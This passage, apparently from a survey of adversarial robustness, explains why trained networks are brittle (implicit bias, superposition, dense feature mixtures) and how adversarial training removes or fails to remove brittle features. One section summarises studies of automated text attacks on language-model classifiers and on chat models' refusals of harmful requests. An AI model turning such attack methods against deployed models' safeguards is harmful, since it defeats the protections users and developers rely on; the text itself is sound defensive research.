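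In the robust network, every bias is −1, so a unit stays off unless the input is close to its own example. An attacker has to move an input by √d/2 to switch on any other unit. For d = 10,000, the network withstands any perturbation smaller than 50. The brittle network has weights half as large and no biases, so every unit that does not match the input is on the verge of switching on. An attacker can switch on half of the units by pushing the input slightly towards all examples of the other class at once, and the combined output of these units then exceeds that of the correct one. A perturbation of 2√2 ≈ 2.8 is enough in any dimension.

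Ordinary training favours weights that are small relative to the scores they produce. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training with the usual losses keeps scaling the weights up, but their relative sizes settle. Earlier theorems show that these relative sizes approach those of a solution of the optimality conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1. The brittle network achieves the same scores as the robust one with smaller weights and biases.

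Vardi and colleagues prove that every two-layer network that satisfies these conditions is brittle, whatever its width, if the training examples are nearly orthogonal and not too numerous. In experiments with random labels, they varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units, and the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network hardly changed. The networks also remained brittle when the examples far outnumbered the dimensions.

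Those results concern training examples, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends them to new inputs. The data form k clusters, each with a single label, whose centres are nearly orthogonal and have length √d. A network with one hidden unit per cluster classifies new inputs correctly and withstands perturbations of √d/8. Ordinary training also produces a network that classifies new inputs correctly, but if both labels are common, a perturbation of order √(d/k) is enough to make it misclassify them. With many clusters, this is much smaller than √d.

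Neither a lack of data nor a lack of parameters explains this failure. The theorem holds for any width and for training sets ranging from slightly more than k examples to very large ones. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust on the same data. The law of robustness does not predict the failure either, because it only limits networks with too few parameters.

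The result fits the useful-feature explanation. The perturbation that fools the network points along the sum of one class's cluster centres minus the sum of the other's. A linear classifier that uses only this direction labels new inputs correctly, so the direction is a useful feature, and it is non-robust once the perturbation budget is large enough to reverse it. The networks rely on it even though each cluster also provides a robust feature. Because the direction depends only on the data, the same perturbation fools every network that training can reach, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

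These theorems cover two-layer networks under ordinary training, continued until the weights settle into their final proportions. Adversarial training minimises a different loss, so it may still find the robust network. Deeper networks may also behave differently, although Gilmer and colleagues saw a related effect when further training turned a perfect sphere classifier into a brittle one. Nakkiran also cites a task from Bubeck and colleagues for which a robust classifier exists but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can learn one in a reasonable time.

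### Model size in language models

Language models cover a far wider range of sizes than the image networks in these experiments. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia research models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained the models on six classification tasks, such as detecting spam, and attacked them with three automated methods that add text to the input. The added text is visible, so nothing like the limits on pixel changes applies, but the researchers checked that the correct label stayed the same. They measured the share of correct answers that an attack turned into errors.

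Without adversarial training, larger models were often but not always more robust. When the Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Standard accuracy did not show how robust a model was either, since even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of ordinary emails correctly.

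In one other test, which measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models kept refusing harmful requests under attack, robustness increased with every step in model size. Howe and colleagues attribute this consistency to the safety training that the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. But the chat models also had to write answers instead of choosing between two labels, so the test does not isolate the effect of safety training.

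Adversarial training gave clearer evidence. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each example took more to process. They were also often more robust to a kind of attack not used in training. This resembles the results for images, where size helps most reliably when training penalises brittle patterns.

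In Howe and colleagues' summary, earlier studies of language models had mixed results. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were somewhat harder for human testers to break, but compared only three sizes. Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that attacks which exploit long prompts often work better on larger models. In 2025, Zaremba and colleagues suggested that robustness reliably improves when a model computes for longer before answering, a benefit that would come from computation rather than parameters.

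Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, attacks succeeded more often when attackers and defenders both doubled their computing power. The attackers' advantage shrank as the models grew, and the researchers suggest that sufficiently large, adversarially trained models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. None of the models in the study, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, had reached that point.

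## Superposition: more features than dimensions

The law of robustness measures a model's capacity by its number of parameters. Capacity also depends on width, the number of dimensions in which a layer represents its input. A layer with 20 units outputs 20 numbers, so at most 20 directions in its output can be at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more than 20 features as directions, some of them must overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that the presence of one feature changes how strongly another appears to be present. A "feature" here is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction, such as a curve or a dog's snout, whether or not it predicts the label. This differs slightly from the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues.

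### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to compress a list of n numbers into m numbers and then restore the original list. Each number in the list is a feature. It is zero with probability S, known as the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

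where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned constant for each feature. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′.

When the features are rarely zero, the trained network gives each of the m most important ones its own dimension and drops the rest. When the features are sparse, it represents more than m of them in overlapping directions.

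Storing three features in two dimensions shows how superposition can reduce errors. Training places the features' directions 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which recovers the original values exactly. Errors occur only when two or more features are active at once. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, that happens on 0.7% of inputs. A network that dropped the third feature would make an error on 5% of inputs. Without ReLU, the two false readings of −1/2 would remain, which is why a linear version of the network never benefits from superposition.

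### How overlap magnifies a perturbation

Ordinary inputs rarely activate many overlapping features together, but an attacker can do so on purpose. Before the constant and ReLU, the reading of feature i is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j$$

The terms with j ≠ i exist only because of superposition, and their coefficients Wᵢ·Wⱼ are the interference weights. An attacker who may change the input by an L2 distance of ε moves this reading furthest by changing each feature in proportion to its coefficient. For n directions of length 1 that spread evenly over m dimensions, the largest change is

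$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\sum_{j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}\;=\;\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

The right-hand side follows because the squared lengths of the n directions add up to n, and spreading the directions evenly puts an amount n/m of this sum along every direction in the space.

With three features in two dimensions, the coefficients are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Their squares add up to 1.5, so a change of length ε can move the reading by √1.5 ε, or about 1.22ε. To lower the reading by that much, the attacker reduces the first feature by 0.82ε and raises each of the other two by 0.41ε. One third of the effect comes from these two features, which should not affect the reading. With 400 features in 20 dimensions, the reading can move by 4.5ε, and 95% of the effect comes from the other 399 features. A random change of the same length would typically move the reading by only 0.22ε.

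Elhage and colleagues describe the same quantity from the feature's side, as the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. In their trained networks, features often settled into regular shapes with characteristic fractions. The formula gives the largest change for each shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Largest change in one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
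| No overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00ε |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.15ε |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.22ε |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.41ε |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 1.58ε |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.63ε |
| Even spread | 400 | 20 | 1/20 | 4.47ε |

The formula leaves out the constant and ReLU, and it assumes that the attacker can change every feature freely. In an image network, the attacker can change only the pixels, and the earlier layers determine which combinations of features a small pixel change can produce. The formula therefore describes the weakness of one layer and cannot predict the robust accuracy of a whole network.

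Elhage and colleagues measured the toy model's vulnerability to perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient attacks worked badly because, on very sparse data, the ReLU units were off 99% of the time and provided no gradient. The researchers instead calculated the best perturbation against each feature and kept the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This is unsurprising given the calculation above, because the network's loss squares its errors and the square of the largest change is ε²n/m.

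### Why unlimited data does not remove it

In Schmidt's Gaussian task, a classifier is brittle because its weights contain estimation errors, which shrink as the training set grows. Interference weights instead come from having fewer dimensions than features, so the superposition account is a version of the capacity explanation. In the triangle example, overlap reduces the average error because two features rarely occur together, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of how rarely they do. Elhage and colleagues note that the best network for an infinite supply of sparse data still uses superposition and is still open to attack.

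A wider layer does not necessarily help. As long as the data contain far more features than the layer has dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the toy network learns. The ratio n/m stays the same, and so does the largest change. Robustness improves only when the network runs out of features worth representing. This differs from the law of robustness, under which every additional parameter reduces the lower bound on steepness for a given dataset.

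Real networks are often short of dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), who give both examples in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suspect that making models larger will not end the shortage, because larger language models seem to represent more features too.

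### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, argues that superposition may be the main cause. They offer one theoretical argument and three experiments.

In theory, superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples. On this account, perturbations look like noise because they combine many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target, and adversarial training lowers standard accuracy because a network that gives up superposition can represent fewer features. The other four facts are that adversarial examples exist in nearly all networks, that they transfer between networks, that adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret,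 and that networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples. This breadth is attractive, but the researchers knew all six facts before they proposed the explanation, and the useful-feature explanation also covers several of them.

In their first experiment, Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, by changing the share of active features from 100% down to 10%. Sparser data produced more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to a one-step gradient attack. With the calculated attack of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Under the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. The √(n/m) formula does not predict this dip, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as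 their number.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison. To avoid this problem, Gorton and Lewis's second experiment changed the networks' robustness and measured the effect on superposition. At each level of sparsity, they trained new toy networks on equal parts clean and adversarial examples. These networks were more robust and had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In the one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network. Many of the adversarially trained networks were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, but eliminated superposition completely only with perturbations as large as 80% of the input's length.

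The third experiment used ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct a layer's output from a few learned features. With 8, 16 or 32 features active at a time, the autoencoders reconstructed the layer outputs of more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition.

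Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower error, but the useful-feature explanation provides a possible one. A network that drops thousands of non-robust features during adversarial training has less superposition and is easier to reconstruct. Superposition would then have fallen because the network became robust, and it need not have caused the original weakness. To show that it did, someone would have to change superposition directly in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do.

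They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. In the network's last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. In the earlier stages, PGD raised it by 12% to 39%. A one-step attack raised the last-stage count by only 2%. However, the autoencoders were trained on ordinary images, so some of the additional features may reflect how unusual the attacked images were.

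### A classification task with a known answer

The toy model only reconstructs its input, so it cannot misclassify anything. Stevinson and colleagues designed a version that classifies its input. Each input is a sparse list of numbers divided into k blocks, one per class, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the list into m numbers and computes k scores from them, without any ReLU. Because the labeling rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct label after every perturbation and count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct label did not.

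For this network, the best perturbation for raising the score of class t above that of class s is

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attacker changes the inputs of every other class too, in proportion to how far its direction agrees with w_t − w_s. Suppose that class 1 points east and class 2 points north in a two-dimensional space. If class 3 points north-east, an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves its inputs alone. If class 3 points south-east, the attack lowers its inputs sharply. Both networks squeeze three classes into two dimensions, but they are vulnerable to different perturbations.

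PGD found perturbations very close to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because in a linear network the gradient always has the form of the equation, whether or not the directions overlap. An independent replication in 2026 found the same close match in networks that had a separate dimension for every class, where the attacks failed.

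The success rate of the attacks is more informative. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many dimensions as classes. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.2 fell steeply, and the replication found the same trend:

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
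|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replication trained its networks four times as long and attacked them with larger steps from random starting points, which may explain why individual figures differ.

Overlap between classes explains the decline in robust accuracy better than the number of classes does, although networks lower in the table also have more classes. The network with ten classes in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, while the network with eight classes in two dimensions, whose classes overlapped more, had 11.1%. In the replication, the figures were 70.5% and 18.7%.

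### Transfer through shared geometry

A perturbation designed for one pattern of overlap should fail against a network with a different pattern. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two of their toy networks have the same best perturbations if the directions in one are a rotated copy of those in the other, since rotation leaves all the overlaps unchanged. The data determine whether separately trained networks arrive at the same arrangement. Elhage and colleagues had observed that features that often occur together have directions at right angles where there is room, while features that rarely occur together overlap.

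To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions on three kinds of data, starting from different random weights. When the inputs for different classes were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. In the third kind of data, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together. This fixed the order of the classes almost completely, and 98% of attacks transferred. The replication also found that as the correlation rose, the arrangements became more similar and more attacks transferred.

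These results weaken the argument that perturbations transfer because networks share useful features. In the toy task, perturbations transfer because correlations in the data lead different networks to overlap features in the same way, even though the perturbation never changes which class is correct. Overlapping features can also produce Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations, which would exploit overlaps that differ between networks.

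### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained twelve-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them together through a stack of layers. Just before the final scores, they inserted a narrow layer with 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions for the ten classes. They used only the final weights to predict how an attack on one class would affect the scores of classes not involved in the attack. They compared these predictions with how strongly the actual perturbation pushed the image towards each of those classes. In one example, a perturbation that changed the classification from truck to car also pushed the image away from "horse" and towards "ship", as predicted from the overlaps.

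| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between prediction and attack | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, L∞ budget 2/255 | Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation was stronger in narrower layers, and the same trend appeared on three other image collections and with two other network designs. Part of the trend follows from arithmetic. When all ten scores depend on only two numbers, the changes in the "truck" and "car" scores normally determine the changes in the other eight, so a strong correlation is hard to avoid.

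A more serious difficulty is that widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points, although it reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on corrupted images rose with standard accuracy while accuracy under attack did not, and conclude that the weakness to attack is not a general effect of low capacity. But the small gain from widening the layer shows that overlap there was not the main cause either. The overlaps determined which other scores moved during an attack but had little influence on whether it succeeded. Features may also overlap in the twelve earlier layers, where the researchers did not control superposition.

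Features can overlap even when no layer is deliberately made narrow. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces the number of directions in which a network's internal representation varies. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a layer with 384 dimensions. When they increased the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of directions fell from 29 to 6, while the correlation between predicted and actual attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A penalty meant to prevent overfitting may therefore increase interference. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and allow that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with ample capacity.

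### Confounding, measurement and network shape

Elhage and colleagues originally found only a correlation. Vulnerability might rise with the number of features even if overlap were harmless, because a network that learns more features gives an attacker more to manipulate. This explanation fails in the toy model, where, without superposition, changing one input feature affects only the matching output, so additional features don't help an attacker. The comparison of eight and ten classes is also evidence against it. It remains possible in image networks, because nobody has varied overlap throughout a network while holding its features fixed.

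Another objection is that the measure of features per dimension depends on the scale of the weights. Elhage and colleagues calculated it by adding up the squares of all the weights in W and dividing by m. In many classifiers, doubling all the weights of a layer would quadruple this measure without changing a single prediction. The toy model does not allow such rescaling, because it uses the same matrix to compress and to restore, so doubling the weights would spoil the restored list. The measure also broadly agreed with the fraction of a dimension per feature, which does not depend on the scale of the weights. Both replies are sound for the toy model, but they do not justify applying the measure to ordinary classifiers.

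In 2022, Huang and colleagues found that, on real tasks, deep networks with narrow layers were more robust than shallow networks with wide layers and the same number of parameters. This is the opposite of what we would expect if narrow layers force more features to overlap. Defenders of the superposition account reply that a deep network can distribute its features over many layers, so its narrow layers need not be more crowded. The counter-argument is that each layer has to pass on everything that later layers need, and a narrow layer must pack this information more densely. Settling the dispute would require measuring how many features each layer carries, which comparing the robustness of the two shapes does not do.

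Bereska and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition. They calculated the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activity, which is high when many features share the activity and low when a few dominate. From this they derived the number of effective features, which is the number of neurons the network would need to represent the same information without interference. In toy models, the measure agreed closely with the true number.

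Adversarial training sometimes increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust, which contradicts the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. According to Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training added features on simple tasks when the network had capacity to spare, and removed them when the task was complex or capacity was limited. The ResNet18 results of Gorton and Lewis fit the second case, because ImageNet is a complex task for a small network.

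One can defend the superposition account by distinguishing the number of features from the harm their overlaps do. The attack formula depends on the sum of squared overlaps, and a network could add features while rearranging the others so that their worst combinations do less damage. Gorton and Lewis likewise found toy networks that were more robust than their feature counts suggested. But if a rising feature count can accompany either more or less robustness, a count from a sparse autoencoder no longer tests the account, and the ResNet18 experiment gives it much less support.

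### A rival to useful features, or their mechanism

Superposition cannot be the only source of brittle patterns. Logistic regression has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet the logistic regression model that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified almost every perturbed digit. On the task that Tsipras and colleagues studied, any highly accurate classifier is brittle, however many dimensions it has. Useful non-robust features in the data can explain both cases on their own. By contrast, the data that Stevinson and colleagues used do not force a network to be brittle, since a network with a dimension for every class is both accurate and robust.

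Under the useful-feature explanation, a feature is brittle because a small change in the pixels reverses it. Under superposition, the feature may be robust in the image, while the network's reading of it is brittle because neighbouring features interfere. Stevinson and colleagues observe that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another. The formal definition of Ilyas and colleagues does not distinguish the two cases, because a reading disturbed by many irrelevant neighbouring features is the kind of mixture that Goh constructed by hand.

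Fixed relabelling can separate predictive non-robust features from interference between unrelated features. If a perturbation towards "frog" consists mostly of features unrelated to frogs, learning them from the relabelled images would not help a new network classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues' network did succeed on real test images, which is hard to explain by interference.

Gorton and Lewis answer that the overlapping features are themselves useful. This would be true if features that occur together in the data also lie close together in the network, because a perturbation towards "frog" would then contain features that often accompany frogs. Elhage and colleagues found some support for this in toy networks. When the networks had too few dimensions to keep correlated features at right angles, training moved those features close together or merged them, and the same happened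 in the replication's classifiers. If Gorton and Lewis are right, superposition is part of the mechanism by which useful features become brittle, and the two explanations are compatible. But their answer fails where a network has room to keep correlated features at right angles, because the overlaps then fall on features that rarely occur together.

A direct test would repeat the fixed relabelling experiment on the toy classification task, where the experimenter knows every feature and can control the overlaps and correlations. If the second network succeeds only when correlated features lie close together, superposition is a possible mechanism for the CIFAR-10 result. If the network fails whether or not they do, that result must have another source.

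Another test is whether attacks transfer between accurate image classifiers. The transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 placed their classes in similar arrangements every time, with "cat" close to "dog", apparently because they confused the same pairs of classes. When the researchers started from a network already trained on 14 million other images, accuracy came close to 100% and the arrangement varied at random between runs. If attacks transfer because networks share the same overlap in their final layers, they should transfer poorly between these accurate networks. If they transfer well, the networks must share a weakness in their earlier layers or rely on the same useful features.

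## Removing brittle patterns from data and from trained models

Cleansing is any procedure that removes brittle patterns from a training set or a trained model while keeping the predictive robust ones. Nobody can list a large network's brittle patterns by inspecting it, so developers have to judge a cleansing method by how the network behaves afterwards.

### What successful cleansing requires

A network cleansed of brittle patterns needs high robust accuracy under attacks adapted to the defence, so a fair test uses new perturbations computed on the edited network. Perturbations computed for the unedited version show only whether the attack transfers to the edited one. That result can be misleading, because Nakkiran's ensemble attack almost never fooled a newly trained network that had no defence.

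The network must also keep its standard accuracy, though some loss may be unavoidable. A classifier that gives every image the same label resists every attack and is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, so a robust accuracy below 10% is worthless on that dataset. Tsipras and colleagues describe a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, so the fair comparison there is with the best robust classifier, not an ordinary one.

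Finally, the pattern must be gone, not just hidden from the gradient that the attacker follows. One warning sign is accuracy that stops falling as the perturbation budget grows, because a large enough change should defeat any useful classifier. Another is that perturbations made for a different network work better than those made directly for the network being tested, as happened with the adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues. Fixed relabelling is a more direct check. If the tested network no longer uses useful non-robust features, a new network trained on the relabelled images perturbed for it should not learn to recognise ordinary images. This check misses sampling artefacts, which would not help the new network even if the tested network still used them.

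### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training runs PGD against the current network for every batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Ten-step PGD needs ten gradient computations and the weight update needs one more, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) cites a study in which no approach other than adversarial training withstood carefully designed attacks.

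Besides requiring more computation, the method lowers standard accuracy, does badly on rare examples, can overfit late in training and may leave many wrong labels memorised.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to know what adversarial training changes inside a network. They propose that it mostly keeps the features that ordinary training has found and removes a small contaminated part from each one. They call this feature purification, and prove that it happens in a two-layer network trained on data of the form

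$$x = Mz+\xi,\qquad y=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} w^\star_j z_j\Big)$$

The columns of M, M₁ to M_d, are patterns at right angles to one another, such as edges in particular places. The number zⱼ gives the strength of pattern j in the input, and ξ is noise. Each input contains only about k of the d patterns, where k is smaller than √d. The weight w*ⱼ determines how pattern j counts towards the label, and all the weights have similar magnitudes. Researchers often use this kind of model, called sparse coding, to describe images, speech and text.

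One robust classifier for this task measures every pattern, ignores readings below about 1/(2√k), and adds up the rest with the right signs. An attacker who spreads a small change over all d patterns leaves the absent ones below the threshold, so they have no effect. This classifier withstands any perturbation much shorter than 1/√k. A linear classifier cannot ignore small readings, so a perturbation of length about 1/√d defeats it. A network with ReLU units can represent the threshold, because a negative bias keeps each unit off until its reading is large enough.

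Ordinary training finds most of this solution. Some hidden units start with random weights that happen to match one pattern slightly better than the others, and training enlarges this advantage until the unit's weights point mainly along that pattern. But training also adds a little of every other pattern. Apart from constants and overall scale, the weights of such a unit become

$$w_i\;\approx\; M_j\;+\;\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} w^\star_{j'}M_{j'}$$

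Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture.

An example shows why the mixture is harmless until someone attacks the network. Suppose there are a million patterns and each input contains 400 of them, each with a strength of +0.05 or −0.05, so that the input has length 1. The label is the sign of the sum of the strengths, and the network has one hidden unit per pattern. Each coefficient in the mixture is then 400/1,000,000 = 0.0004, but the million small terms together have length 0.4.

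An ordinary input contains only 400 of the patterns in the mixture, and their signs mostly cancel. The mixture therefore changes a unit's reading by about 0.0004, compared with 0.05 from the unit's own pattern. An attacker can spread a perturbation of length 0.01 over all million patterns, aligned with the mixture, which changes every reading by 0.004. About 400 units are on, so the score moves by 1.6, enough to reverse the answer on roughly four inputs in five. Without the mixtures, no perturbation of that length could move the score by more than 0.2.

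### Why more data leaves the mixtures in place

Gradient descent moves the weights in directions that correlate with the label on average, and one such direction is the combination of all patterns, each weighted by its w*ⱼ. This direction is a property of the data distribution, so a larger sample only determines it more precisely. Training on ordinary inputs also does little to remove the combination, because it hardly affects performance on them. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that even with unlimited examples, a penalty on large weights and extremely long training, the trained network has near-perfect standard accuracy but almost no robust accuracy.

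The mixtures don't result from superposition either, since the patterns are at right angles and the network has more hidden units than there are patterns. Training doesn't produce a robust network even though one would fit the data equally well, as in the theorem of Frei and colleagues. The most damaging direction again depends only on the data, so the same perturbation transfers to every network trained on it.

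Whether a dense mixture is a useful non-robust feature is less clear. Without noise, a linear classifier can label every input correctly using only the mixture direction. With strong noise, that classifier is unreliable, yet training still adds the mixture to units that have learned to filter out the noise. Allen-Zhu and Li consider their theorems strong support for the useful-feature explanation. The theorems partly support it by ruling out a shortage of data, but the mixture contributes almost nothing to the network's standard accuracy. The mixture is closer to those Goh constructed, which combine a useful robust part with a fragile part that doesn't help.

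### How adversarial training removes them

Perturbed inputs have a large component along the mixture direction, with a sign that favours the wrong label. The mixture now raises the loss, so gradient descent shrinks it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarially training an ordinarily trained network brings the robust error close to zero. A one-step attack is enough, and the guarantee covers every perturbation of the same length, not only those the attack finds. The weights change little. In the numerical example, a unit's weights before and after purification have a cosine similarity of 0.93.

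A more limited model could not achieve this. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and a linearised version of their network all have a robust error of about one half or more on this kind of data, even where a linear classifier can separate the unperturbed classes perfectly. Removing the brittle patterns therefore requires some capacity, although a lack of capacity did not cause them.

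They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34. Ordinary training gave 93.9% standard accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at every budget. They then compared adversarial training from random weights with adversarial training from the ordinarily trained network.

| Budget | From random weights: standard | From random weights: robust | From ordinary network: standard | From ordinary network: robust |
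|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4/255 | 82.3% | 61.4% | 83.9% | 61.9% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 71.6% | 45.7% | 73.7% | 46.0% |
| L2, 0.5 | 78.3% | 59.8% | 79.2% | 60.0% |
| L2, 1 | 64.3% | 42.3% | 65.5% | 42.2% |

Starting from the brittle network did no harm, as expected if its features were mostly sound. The L∞ attacks used only seven PGD steps, so stronger attacks would probably lower the robust accuracy figures.

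Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much individual units change during adversarial training. They took an adversarially trained network, froze its lower layers and reset its upper layers to random weights. They then trained the upper layers, first in the ordinary way and then adversarially. In the lowest retrained layer, most units' weights pointed in similar directions before and after the adversarial stage, and had little in common with their random starting values. The comparison somewhat favours purification because the researchers stopped the adversarial stage as soon as the network regained its earlier accuracy, and they explain that units may drift or even swap places if training continues.

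They also rebuilt images and perturbations from as few learned features as possible. Rebuilding photographs took fewer features from adversarially trained networks than from ordinary ones. Perturbations made for ordinary networks needed many of these robust features at once, more than perturbations made for adversarially trained networks did. The theory predicts these results if ordinary networks contain dense mixtures and adversarial training removes them.

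The theory does not explain the loss of standard accuracy. In the sparse-coding model, purification barely reduces standard accuracy because the mixtures contribute almost nothing to ordinary predictions. In the experiment at 8/255, however, standard accuracy fell by at least 20 points. Adversarial training on photographs must therefore do more than remove useless mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity.

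### When adversarial training fails to discard brittle features

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the best solution of the adversarial training problem ignores the weak features in their task, but the training algorithm may not reach that solution. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) treats training as a game between an attacker, who chooses perturbations, and a defender, who chooses a linear classifier. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbations for the previous classifier, and the defender then fits a new classifier to the perturbed data.

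In this game, a feature is non-robust if its mean is no larger than the budget. Suppose its mean is 0.01 on the label's side and the budget is 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves the mean to −0.01. The feature now predicts the label with the opposite sign, so the next classifier gives it a negative weight. The attacker then moves the mean to 0.03, and the next classifier's weight is positive again. The weight keeps changing sign and never settles at zero. According to the paper's theorem, training fails to converge when there are enough such features, the budget is more than twice their means, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

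The attacker in this example pushes too far. If the attacker moved the mean exactly to zero, the feature would carry no information and the defender would drop it. The paper proves that this happens at the Nash equilibrium, the state in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. A developer can also reach a robust classifier by writing the worst perturbation into the loss, so that it changes whenever the weights do:

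$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. A weight of size w on the example feature gains 0.01w on average but incurs a penalty of 0.02w, so the best weight is zero.

The paper tested alternating training and the closed-form loss on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that is right 70% of the time. Alternating training gave 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The closed-form loss removed the weak features, which lowered standard accuracy to 70% but raised robust accuracy to 70%.

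The failure depends on how long the defender trains against old perturbations. When the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the two methods were about equally robust if the attacker recomputed the perturbations after every weight update. With one extra update between attacks, the robust accuracy of alternating training fell by 10 points, and with two it fell by almost 20. Adversarial training of deep networks normally recomputes the perturbations for every update, which may explain how well it works. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but it gives a reason to distrust any shortcut that reuses perturbations.

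### Starting from an ordinary network

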